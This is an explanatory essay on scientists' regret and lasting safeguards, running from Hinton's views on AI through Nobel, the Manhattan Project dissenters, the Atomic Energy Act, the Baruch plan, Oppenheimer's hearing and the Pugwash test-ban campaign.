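# Inventors' Regret and Safety Rules: From the Atomic Bomb to AI

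## What counts as an inventor's regret, and what counts as a lasting safeguard?

Inventors' regret is a loose term for scientists or designers publicly reassessing a technology they helped to create. The best-known examples are the physicists who built the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Later ones include the biologists who first spliced genes in the 1970s, the designers of social media and, since 2023, leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these people voiced unease and also asked for limits on the technology, and governments, funders or companies sometimes set limits. It is harder to tell whether the regret had much to do with those limits. The answer depends on what counts as regret and what it means for a limit to last.

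### Two kinds of regret

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks since the 1980s underlies today's AI, has drawn a useful distinction between two kinds of regret. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. Firstpost's *'AI will eventually take control'* (2024) reports that when he was asked about regret on the day of the announcement in October, he separated guilt over "doing something you shouldn't have done" from regret over a choice you would make again but which "may in the end not end well". He said he felt only the second. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) covers a press conference in Stockholm that December, where he described guilty regret as regret for doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. He said he had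 none, but wished he had thought about safety earlier.

Hinton gave his reasons a year later, in a conversation with the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports that he had expected AI to be mainly good, in areas such as health care and education, and "wasn't very aware of the risks". He would do the same again with the same knowledge. He regretted "a bit" that AI is coming faster than researchers expected and that there may not be time to work out how to live with it. Zhao (2025), writing up the interview, called this "hindsight regret", which is a good label, though it seems to be the interviewer's and not Hinton's.

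Guilty regret is regret for an act that the person knew, or should have known, was wrong at the time. Hindsight regret is regret over how things turned out, without the belief that the choice was wrong given what the person knew then. Hindsight regret can be strong. A person can say of an outcome what Hinton says in the headline of TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* and still defend the decision that led to it.

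The words "should have known" go beyond Hinton's own definition, but without them anyone could escape guilt by never thinking about consequences. They also make his case less clear-cut. In the Nobel Prize website's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he recalled that Alan Turing had written in the early 1950s about machines becoming smarter than people, and had implied that this would finish us. A critic could fairly say that the warning had been in print for decades. But most computer scientists long thought that neural networks would never work, and someone struggling to get a method accepted has little reason to plan for it outwitting humanity. That defence looks strong for the 1980s but weaker after 2009, by which time two of his students had shown the method slightly beating the best existing techniques at recognising fragments of speech.

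Hinton also defends himself by saying he made little difference. He told Zhao that if he had never worked on AI, things "might have been delayed a week or two". This would not excuse someone who knew the work was wrong, just as a getaway driver is no less guilty because the gang had another driver available. But if Hinton is right, a scientist with second thoughts achieves almost nothing by quitting, and only a rule that also binds the people who would have taken over can change the result.

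### Concern, disclosure and criticism

Much of what passes for inventors' regret is actually anticipatory concern, whistleblowing, or outside criticism. Anticipatory concern is a researcher's public worry about work that has not yet caused harm, so there is nothing yet to regret. The standard example is the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Whistleblowers disclose facts that an employer or a government has hidden, and they may have invented nothing. Outside critics took no part in the work, so they have no actions of their own to regret.

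Whistleblowers, outside critics and regretful inventors persuade in different ways. A whistleblower's documents are evidence whatever one thinks of the whistleblower, and an outside critic has to rely on argument. A regretful inventor relies mostly on credibility, as someone who understands the invention and is speaking against their own interest or reputation. If regret has its own effect on policy, it presumably works through that credibility. It is easy to credit regret with changes that a leaked document or a public campaign caused.

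Popular accounts mix these categories. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, an essay by the blogger dynomight, groups several cases that belong in different ones. Mikhail Kalashnikov, designer of the rifle, comes nearest to guilty regret. In 2012 he asked whether he was "guilty of the deaths of people, even if of enemies", though he left the question open. Alberto Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviation pioneer, voiced hindsight regret in 1932, when he saw aeroplanes fighting near his home and asked a friend why he had made something that became "a cursed weapon of war". The physicist Leo Szilard showed anticipatory concern when he petitioned the US president in July 1945, before any atomic bomb had fallen on a city. Bertha von Suttner, the Austrian peace campaigner who told Alfred Nobel of her worries about dynamite, was an outside critic. The essay includes no whistleblower, but Frances Haugen,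 the product manager who passed Facebook's internal documents to journalists and US regulators in 2021, would be an example. Richard Gatling, who hoped in 1861 that his rapid-firing gun would shrink armies, fits none of the categories because the essay's passage on him contains no regret.

Even this classification is rough. In his lament, Santos-Dumont sounds surprised by how events turned out, even though, as dynomight points out, his own 1904 book had proposed warfare as the main practical use of airships.

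### Alfred Nobel and the missing obituary

Alfred Nobel's regret is the most famous of any inventor's, but it may never have happened. Nobel (1833–1896), a Swedish chemist and manufacturer, patented dynamite in 1867 and left most of his fortune to the prizes that carry his name. In the usual story, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Blame Sloppy Journalism for the Nobel Prizes* retells, a French newspaper confused him with his brother Ludvig, who had died in 1888, and printed an obituary of Alfred as "the merchant of death". Nobel supposedly read it, was appalled and rewrote his will. Some writers add claims about his feelings. Cavendish's *Alfred Nobel* states as fact that "self-loathing" led to the prizes, and Inventors Digest's *Alfred Nobel's historic prizes may have resulted from an erroneous obituary* opens with a biographer's line about a "psychic wound" from which Nobel never recovered.

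The evidence for this story is poor. Sachs (2024), in *Between Research and Responsibility*, traces it to biographies by Nicholas Halasz (1959) and Kenne Fant (1991), the earlier of which came out more than sixty years after Nobel's death. Andrews, in an article for History.com, reports that historians have yet to find an original copy of the newspaper. *Le Figaro* did print a premature notice of Nobel's death, describing him as a man who could "not very easily pass for a benefactor of humanity". Sachs thinks this was too mild to have shaken Nobel, who was used to rough treatment from the French press. That is a guess about Nobel's feelings, so it is weaker evidence against the story than the missing newspaper.

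The dates also give the story little support. Nobel signed his last will in November 1895, more than seven years after the notice, and he stayed involved with weapons during those years. National Geographic (2017) notes that he bought the Bofors foundry, an arms maker, shortly before he died. dynomight quotes him calling his late munitions work "rather fiendish" but "so interesting as purely theoretical problems".

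Nobel's words to von Suttner suggest a theory of deterrence more than remorse. "Perhaps my factories will put an end to war sooner than your congresses", he told her, because nations would recoil and disband their troops once two armies could destroy each other in a second. Someone who believed that would have no reason to feel guilty about stronger explosives. Von Suttner's influence on the will is also better documented than the obituary's. The two corresponded for years, and he asked her to inform and convince him so that he could do something great for her movement. The Nobel Peace Center's *Alfred Nobel* rejects the rumour of guilt and credits her with the peace prize. The centre has an obvious interest in the kinder version, but the correspondence survives, while no one has yet found the obituary. Nobel may still have felt some regret, but the record doesn't show it.

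Ascanio Sobrero, the Italian chemist who first made nitroglycerin, the explosive in dynamite, did express regret. He feared its commercial use and kept the discovery to himself for over a year before publishing in 1847. Later, as accidents mounted, he wrote that he was "almost ashamed to admit to be its discoverer". Sachs, who tells Sobrero's story, mentions no rule that resulted from his fear or shame. The only restriction in Sachs's account followed an 1864 nitroglycerin explosion at Nobel's factory that killed Nobel's younger brother Emil. The local authorities barred Nobel from experimenting with nitroglycerin inside the city, so he moved his work to a barge on a lake. The Nobel Prizes are not a safeguard, whatever Nobel's motive for them was, because they reward achievement and place no limits on explosives.

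### Why regret tends to come late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to control before its harms are known and hardest afterward. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his explanation that too little is known early on to justify intervening, and that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Evgeny Morozov, a critic of technology, quoted a shorter version in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

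Both halves of the dilemma stem from deployment at scale. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies keep changing, and that their effects become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them and scale them up. Deployment at scale also makes a technology hard to change, because by then firms have invested in it and users have arranged their lives around it. For example, nobody could count the deaths from mass motoring until millions of people drove, and by that time towns had grown up around the car.

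Because hindsight regret follows an outcome, it tends to come after a technology has spread, often when the inventor has sold the patent, left the laboratory or lost any say in the matter. By then the inventor has good evidence but little influence. Anticipatory concern comes while the work is still small enough to stop, but the harm is a forecast, and opponents can call it speculation. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, adds that early consequences may be "known only by those closely involved in development work". This is a reason to listen when insiders worry in public, though it also makes their worries hard for outsiders to check.

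The dilemma describes a tendency, and Collingridge did not think it hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and making experts less dogmatic. By the same reasoning, a system of many small units is easier to change later than a few huge plants with specialised infrastructure. These remedies all aim at what he called corrigibility, the ability to correct a decision after it turns out badly.

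The dilemma also fits some technologies poorly. The makers of a weapon know roughly what it will do, because harm is its purpose, but they lack power over its use. The public record probably also makes scientists' doubts seem to come later than they do, because a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous line of work leaves no statement of regret to quote.

### Four tests for a safeguard

A safeguard is a rule, standing body, treaty or design requirement meant to limit harm from a technology. Some safeguards are temporary by design, such as a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work for a time. A durable safeguard has to pass four tests:

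1. It is written down.
2. Someone can enforce it.
3. It has outlived its founders or a change of government.
4. It binds people who never shared the regret.

The approval of new medicines is an everyday example, which Hinton now holds up as a model for the most capable AI systems. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that October, explains that a company cannot declare a new drug safe based only on its own tests. Before selling the drug, it must assemble evidence, submit to independent assessment and persuade a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

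The U.S. requirement to show that a new drug is safe clearly counts as a lasting safeguard. Congress made it law in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse an application, and a company that sells the drug anyway risks prosecution and seizure of its stock. The Act has remained in force under every president since Franklin Roosevelt, and in 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove that drugs work. The law also applies to a chemist who starts a drug company tomorrow, even one who has never hurt anyone and thinks the procedure is a waste of money.

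Suppose instead that a drug maker poisons some of its customers, is sincerely sorry and publishes a promise to test more carefully. The promise is written down, but it fails the other tests. Outsiders can't enforce it, the next chief executive can drop it, and it doesn't bind other drug makers. Remorse can restrain the person who feels it and perhaps some colleagues, but regretful people seldom have the authority to bind everyone else, which is why so many of them end up petitioning governments.

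Drug approval also avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma because it requires companies to test for harm while only trial patients are taking the drug, before doctors and patients depend on it. This works because a trial of a few thousand people is a fair guide to how the drug will affect a million, though trials still miss some rare side effects. Many other technologies can't be tested in such an informative way.

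The four tests measure whether a safeguard lasts, not whether it does any good. A badly drafted law can pass all of them and protect nobody, while a one-year pause that fails most of them may prevent a serious accident. The enforcement test needs particular care because an agency may hold a power for decades and hardly use it.

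## What did the makers of the atomic bomb try to change, and what did they win?

The physicists behind the atomic bomb began trying to control it more than six years before Hiroshima. Between 1939 and 1954 they tried to keep the underlying discovery secret, influence how the United States used the bomb, take atomic energy away from the army, put it under an international authority, and stop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Their one clear political success was the transfer from army to civilian control. They mostly voiced worry about what might happen. Regret came later and was less uniform than legend suggests.

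### The secrecy pact of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had feared a nuclear chain reaction since 1933, before anyone knew how to start one. In January 1939 he learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with neutrons. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could spread, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question and share their results privately. When he put the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs this campaign from the participants' letters and recollections.

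Szilard's approach to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot was muddled. In his first surviving letter to Joliot, dated 2 February, he warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he made no definite request and promised only to send a cable if the Americans agreed on a course. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

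Szilard then came surprisingly close to success. Fermi reluctantly had a journal hold back the Columbia papers, two prominent British physicists promised support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. On 31 March a colleague of Szilard's cabled the full proposal to Paris, and Joliot turned it down within a week. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years off. He also feared losing credit, and money for nuclear power research, to anyone who broke the pact. A garbled news report had convinced his team that the Americans were already publishing. Later that April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work. By then his team had submitted a paper estimating that each split released three to four neutrons, and the paper prompted physicists in Britain and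 Germany to alert their governments.

Efforts to keep fission research secret worked better in 1940 than they had a year earlier. Under pressure from his department, Fermi withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. That June, as France fell, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

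The physicists were making almost the same arguments as in 1939, but the war had changed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Szilard wanted only to keep the bomb from Hitler, not to prevent it altogether, and in 1939 he had drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research.

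### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme run by General Leslie Groves, because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but he stayed for another nine months, so the news about Germany probably mattered more in his decision to leave.

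Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

The usual account of Rotblat's resignation is too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. He had kept his Polish citizenship, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons for wanting only British members. Rotblat first told the story publicly in 1985. For some years after the war, he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Nobody doubts his convictions, which later led him to help found the Pugwash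 conferences on nuclear disarmament. But his resignation had no visible effect on the bomb, and it could not start a debate at Los Alamos because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons.

### The summer of 1945

The most organised dissent came late, from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a warning would remove the shock of a surprise attack. The committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

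The Chicago scientists heard this on 2 June, and seven of them, including Szilard, had written a reply by 11 June. Their chairman was James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) relied more on strategic arguments than humanitarian ones. They warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, and that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, with international and public approval. If there was no hope of an agreement, they thought it better to keep the bomb secret for the time being and extend the American lead.

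Franck and his colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They were less accurate in thinking that, without an agreement, the United States might have to scatter its industry and the population of its big cities.

Stimson's committee had its own scientific panel, whose members were Lawrence, Fermi, Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June the panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientific opinion was divided but that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The members wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon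 beforehand, and they claimed no "special competence" in political and military problems. Oppenheimer signed the report for the panel.

In July Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, polled its scientists at Compton's request. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
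|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Hold a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
| Hold a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then offer another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

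The poll is easy to misuse. Some 72% chose one of two options that called for a demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use, so most did not want an immediate all-out attack. But 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full military use. The most popular answer is also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over empty land or a bomb on a naval base.

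Szilard's petition to President Truman was more openly moral. An early version opposed using the bomb at all, but he softened it to win signatures. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, where the military soon stopped the petition from circulating.

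The petition failed at Los Alamos, where Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, did not circulate it. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) quotes Teller's later claim, made with shame, that Oppenheimer "talked me out of it". But in his letter to Szilard that July, Teller gave his own reasons: having worked on the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide its use, and using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. The letter is better evidence than a recollection from decades later, after Teller and Oppenheimer had become famous enemies.

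None of these efforts changed how the United States used the bomb. The Interim Committee had settled its advice before Franck's group began writing, and it reaffirmed that advice on 21 June. When Franck took his report to Washington, an aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Szilard's petition went from Compton to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's office filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Secrecy also kept most project workers from knowing enough to sign the petition.

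Faster delivery might not have helped. The officials' own scientific advisers disagreed with the dissenters, and the scientists had already handed over the work that gave them leverage. The formal conditions in Szilard's final petition were also weaker than its reputation suggests. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan rejected them two days later. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough and did not mention the bomb. But the army had already issued the order to attack on 25 July, the day before the Allies published the terms.

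### How the scientists won civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and Congress had not yet decided who would run atomic energy. The War Department proposed the May–Johnson bill, which was introduced on 3 October 1945. It provided for a part-time commission with very broad powers, a full-time administrator who could be a serving officer, and prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that Representative Andrew May allowed only one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department.

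Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were furious. They sent delegates to Washington to lobby senators, gave interviews and won the support of women's groups, trade unions and farmers. May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October, when Szilard testified. In November the site groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. In Chicago, members of Franck's circle helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, edited the *Bulletin* until he died in 1973.

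Most of their famous senior colleagues disagreed with them. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer among those who found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Garisto, a science writer, says the debate was fiercest at Los Alamos, where loyalty to Oppenheimer was strong.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, after an aide also set out its weaknesses. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a rival bill that provided for five full-time civilian commissioners and freer exchange of research. As part of the campaign, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the censors cut several sentences with no technical content. According to one, as best he could read it under the ink, a surprise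 attack might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

Congress tightened the bill's secrecy rules in response to news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the Senate added a Military Liaison Committee to represent the armed forces. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

It is hard to say how much remorse contributed. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the scientists "talked and acted as if they were the world's guilty men". But many of them had at first supported the bombing, and their case to Congress was largely about military power and the freedom to do physics. Szilard, for example, testified that he worried the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. The scientists were also lucky to find a senator who wanted an issue to make his name.

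The Act gave ownership of the technology to the civilian commission instead of the army. The commission held the reactors, the nuclear material and, at first, nearly all the bombs. The Act did not limit how many bombs the country made, and the stockpile grew from nine in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Act contains nothing about the use of nuclear weapons. The president's sole authority over use grew out of practice. The Act did cover manufacture and physical custody, and it let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces. Truman mostly declined, but from Eisenhower onward the military obtained custody of almost every weapon, so civilian custody lasted about a decade.

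The scientists also got much less openness than they wanted. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, and it cut off cooperation even with Britain, a wartime partner in the project. Still, the Act passes all four tests of a durable safeguard. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and abolished the commission twenty years later, but a civilian department still builds America's nuclear weapons. The rule about who is in charge has lasted, but it falls short of the restraint that Franck and Szilard had asked for.

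### The plan for international control

Most of the campaigners thought civilian control at home was pointless without international control. In January 1946 the United Nations created its own Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department needed an American proposal to put to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the work with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer, a board member, supplied much of the technical thinking.

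The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, argued that inspection was a weak safeguard. If nations could mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out the intention behind each plant. The report proposed instead that an international authority own or control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. National laboratories could do the safer work under licence. Any country running its own uranium mine would then be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain only a limited head start. The United States would hand over its knowledge, and eventually its bombs, in stages that the report left vague.

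Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan, which dismayed Lilienthal. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. He presented this version on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, then discuss controls.

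The Soviet Union objected to losing the veto, to foreign ownership and inspection of its industry, and to letting the Americans keep their bombs while everyone else opened their mines. At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect because the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviets could block it there.

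Supporters of the original report blamed Baruch. The veto clause gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse and added very little protection, since stopping a great power that broke the agreement would probably require war in any case. American bomb tests in the Pacific that July also made the offer look less sincere.

But most of the Soviet objections applied equally to the Acheson–Lilienthal version. It also required a closed dictatorship to let foreigners survey its territory and run its nuclear industry, while the Americans kept the bomb during the transition. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and his spies had already supplied details of the American design. Truman told Baruch not to give up the American bomb until the rest of the world could not arm. The case that no version could have passed is therefore stronger, though Baruch made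 failure quicker and gave Moscow an easier excuse. Since nobody formally offered the Soviets the original plan, it remains possible that they would have accepted it.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer has become the standard example of a remorseful inventor, partly through lines he spoke later or that others reported. Douglas writes in *The Bitter Aftertaste of "Technical Sweetness"* that his first words after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, were "It worked!" Later, most famously on television in 1965, he recalled thinking of the line from the Bhagavad Gita about becoming death, the destroyer of worlds. The story that he told Truman he had blood on his hands comes from Truman, who despised him for it and whose retellings varied. Oppenheimer did say in a 1947 lecture that physicists had "known sin". But near the end of his life he wrote to the physicist David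 Bohm that he had never expressed regret for his work at Los Alamos. He felt responsible for the bomb but did not think he had been wrong to build it, so he is a poor example of guilty regret.

Oppenheimer's most consequential dissent was over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which he chaired, whether to begin a crash programme to develop one. Such a bomb would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen, and its power had no obvious upper limit. All eight members present that October advised against the programme. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the country should never build the weapon, which might become one "of genocide". The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other nations to join in renouncing it. They argued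 that such a pledge would not depend on inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. The committee also recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

The commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb by three to two, but the military chiefs wanted it, and so did McMahon, who had been the scientists' ally in 1946. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers for seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and ordered the work to go ahead. A few days later twelve physicists asked the government to promise never to use the weapon first, but it did not. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. If he was right, renouncing the bomb would not have stopped the Soviets from building one, though it might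 have slowed both sides.

Less prominent people had already lost their careers for dissenting. Two lists in the same archive file as Szilard's petition sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and show when many of them left the project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others refused the work on principle.

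In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition up to Groves, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's old links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman decided to develop it.

At the hearing, in April 1954, Oppenheimer made the remark that people now quote most often as a warning about scientists. When you see something that is "technically sweet", he said, you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* notes that Hinton has cited the line. Oppenheimer meant it generally, and said the atomic bomb had gone the same way. But he was explaining why his committee's tone would have been different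 had it known in 1949 of the much better hydrogen bomb design that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951. The admission was awkward, since a better design should have strengthened the objection that the weapon might become a means of genocide.

The commission's majority denied that it was punishing Oppenheimer for dissent, and said that it relied on his associations and on defects of character. His own testimony gave this some support, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But the commission had cleared him in 1947 with most of those facts in its files. The main changes since then were the political climate and the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who had been on the other side of that quarrel, was now the commission's chairman. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's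 vital interests in hands he understood better. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his consultant's contract was due to expire.

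## Did scientists' later campaigning bring about the nuclear treaties?

In March 1954, a few months before Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died that September. Over the next two decades, scientists from both sides of the Cold War campaigned against nuclear testing and then against missile defences, and the superpowers signed treaties limiting both. The scientists deserve some of the credit, though probably less than their admirers give them. No treaty now limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal.

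### The Manifesto and the first Pugwash conference

The campaign began in December 1954, when the British philosopher Bertrand Russell broadcast "Man's Peril" on the BBC. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion was the first step toward averting nuclear war. Einstein agreed to sign one a few days before he died, and Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955. In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the danger. The Manifesto expresses great fear of the next war but no regret for having built the bomb. Of its eleven signatories, only Joseph Rotblat had worked at Los Alamos.

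The conference met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, because the Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton would pay for it only if it was held at his lodge there. Twenty-two scientists attended, including three from the Soviet Union. The Pugwash conferences have continued since, and Rotblat was their main organiser for decades.

Pugwash was meant to influence governments through its participants. They came as individuals, talked in private, and then told officials at home what they had learned. Diplomats now call this Track II diplomacy. Its advantage is that participants can discuss concessions freely because they have no authority to commit their governments.

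The participants were less independent than this suggests. The Soviet government chose its delegates, hoped to use the meetings for propaganda, and had at least one KGB agent among them. Some American participants kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show the Soviets that they were worth talking to. These ties limited the scientists' freedom, but they were also the main reason to expect results, because a Soviet physicist could change Soviet policy only if someone in Moscow listened.

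### The test ban of 1963

The test ban took five years to negotiate. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in 1958. Eisenhower joined him five months later, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961. The main technical obstacle to a permanent ban was that a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismometer. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, which the Soviets regarded as spying.

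In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed a way around this. Each country would accept sealed, automatic seismic stations on its soil, soon known as black boxes. That December Khrushchev offered to take three of them. This is the clearest case of a test ban proposal passing from Pugwash to the Kremlin, but the final treaty did not include it. The two sides still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

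*History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), which summarises a survey of the historical literature, reports that some of the negotiators gave Pugwash direct credit for the treaty. Their tributes are real evidence, but a diplomat loses nothing by being generous, and the tributes don't show whether the treaty would have failed without Pugwash.

Public fear of fallout was probably more important. By the late 1950s parents knew that radioactive strontium was getting into milk and children's bones. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, attributes the 1963 ban to protests over health and the environment. Hall writes as an anti-nuclear campaigner, but the treaty's scope gives her view some support. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout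 and allowed those that mostly did not, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. This evidence is not conclusive, because the dispute over inspections would have produced the same scope.

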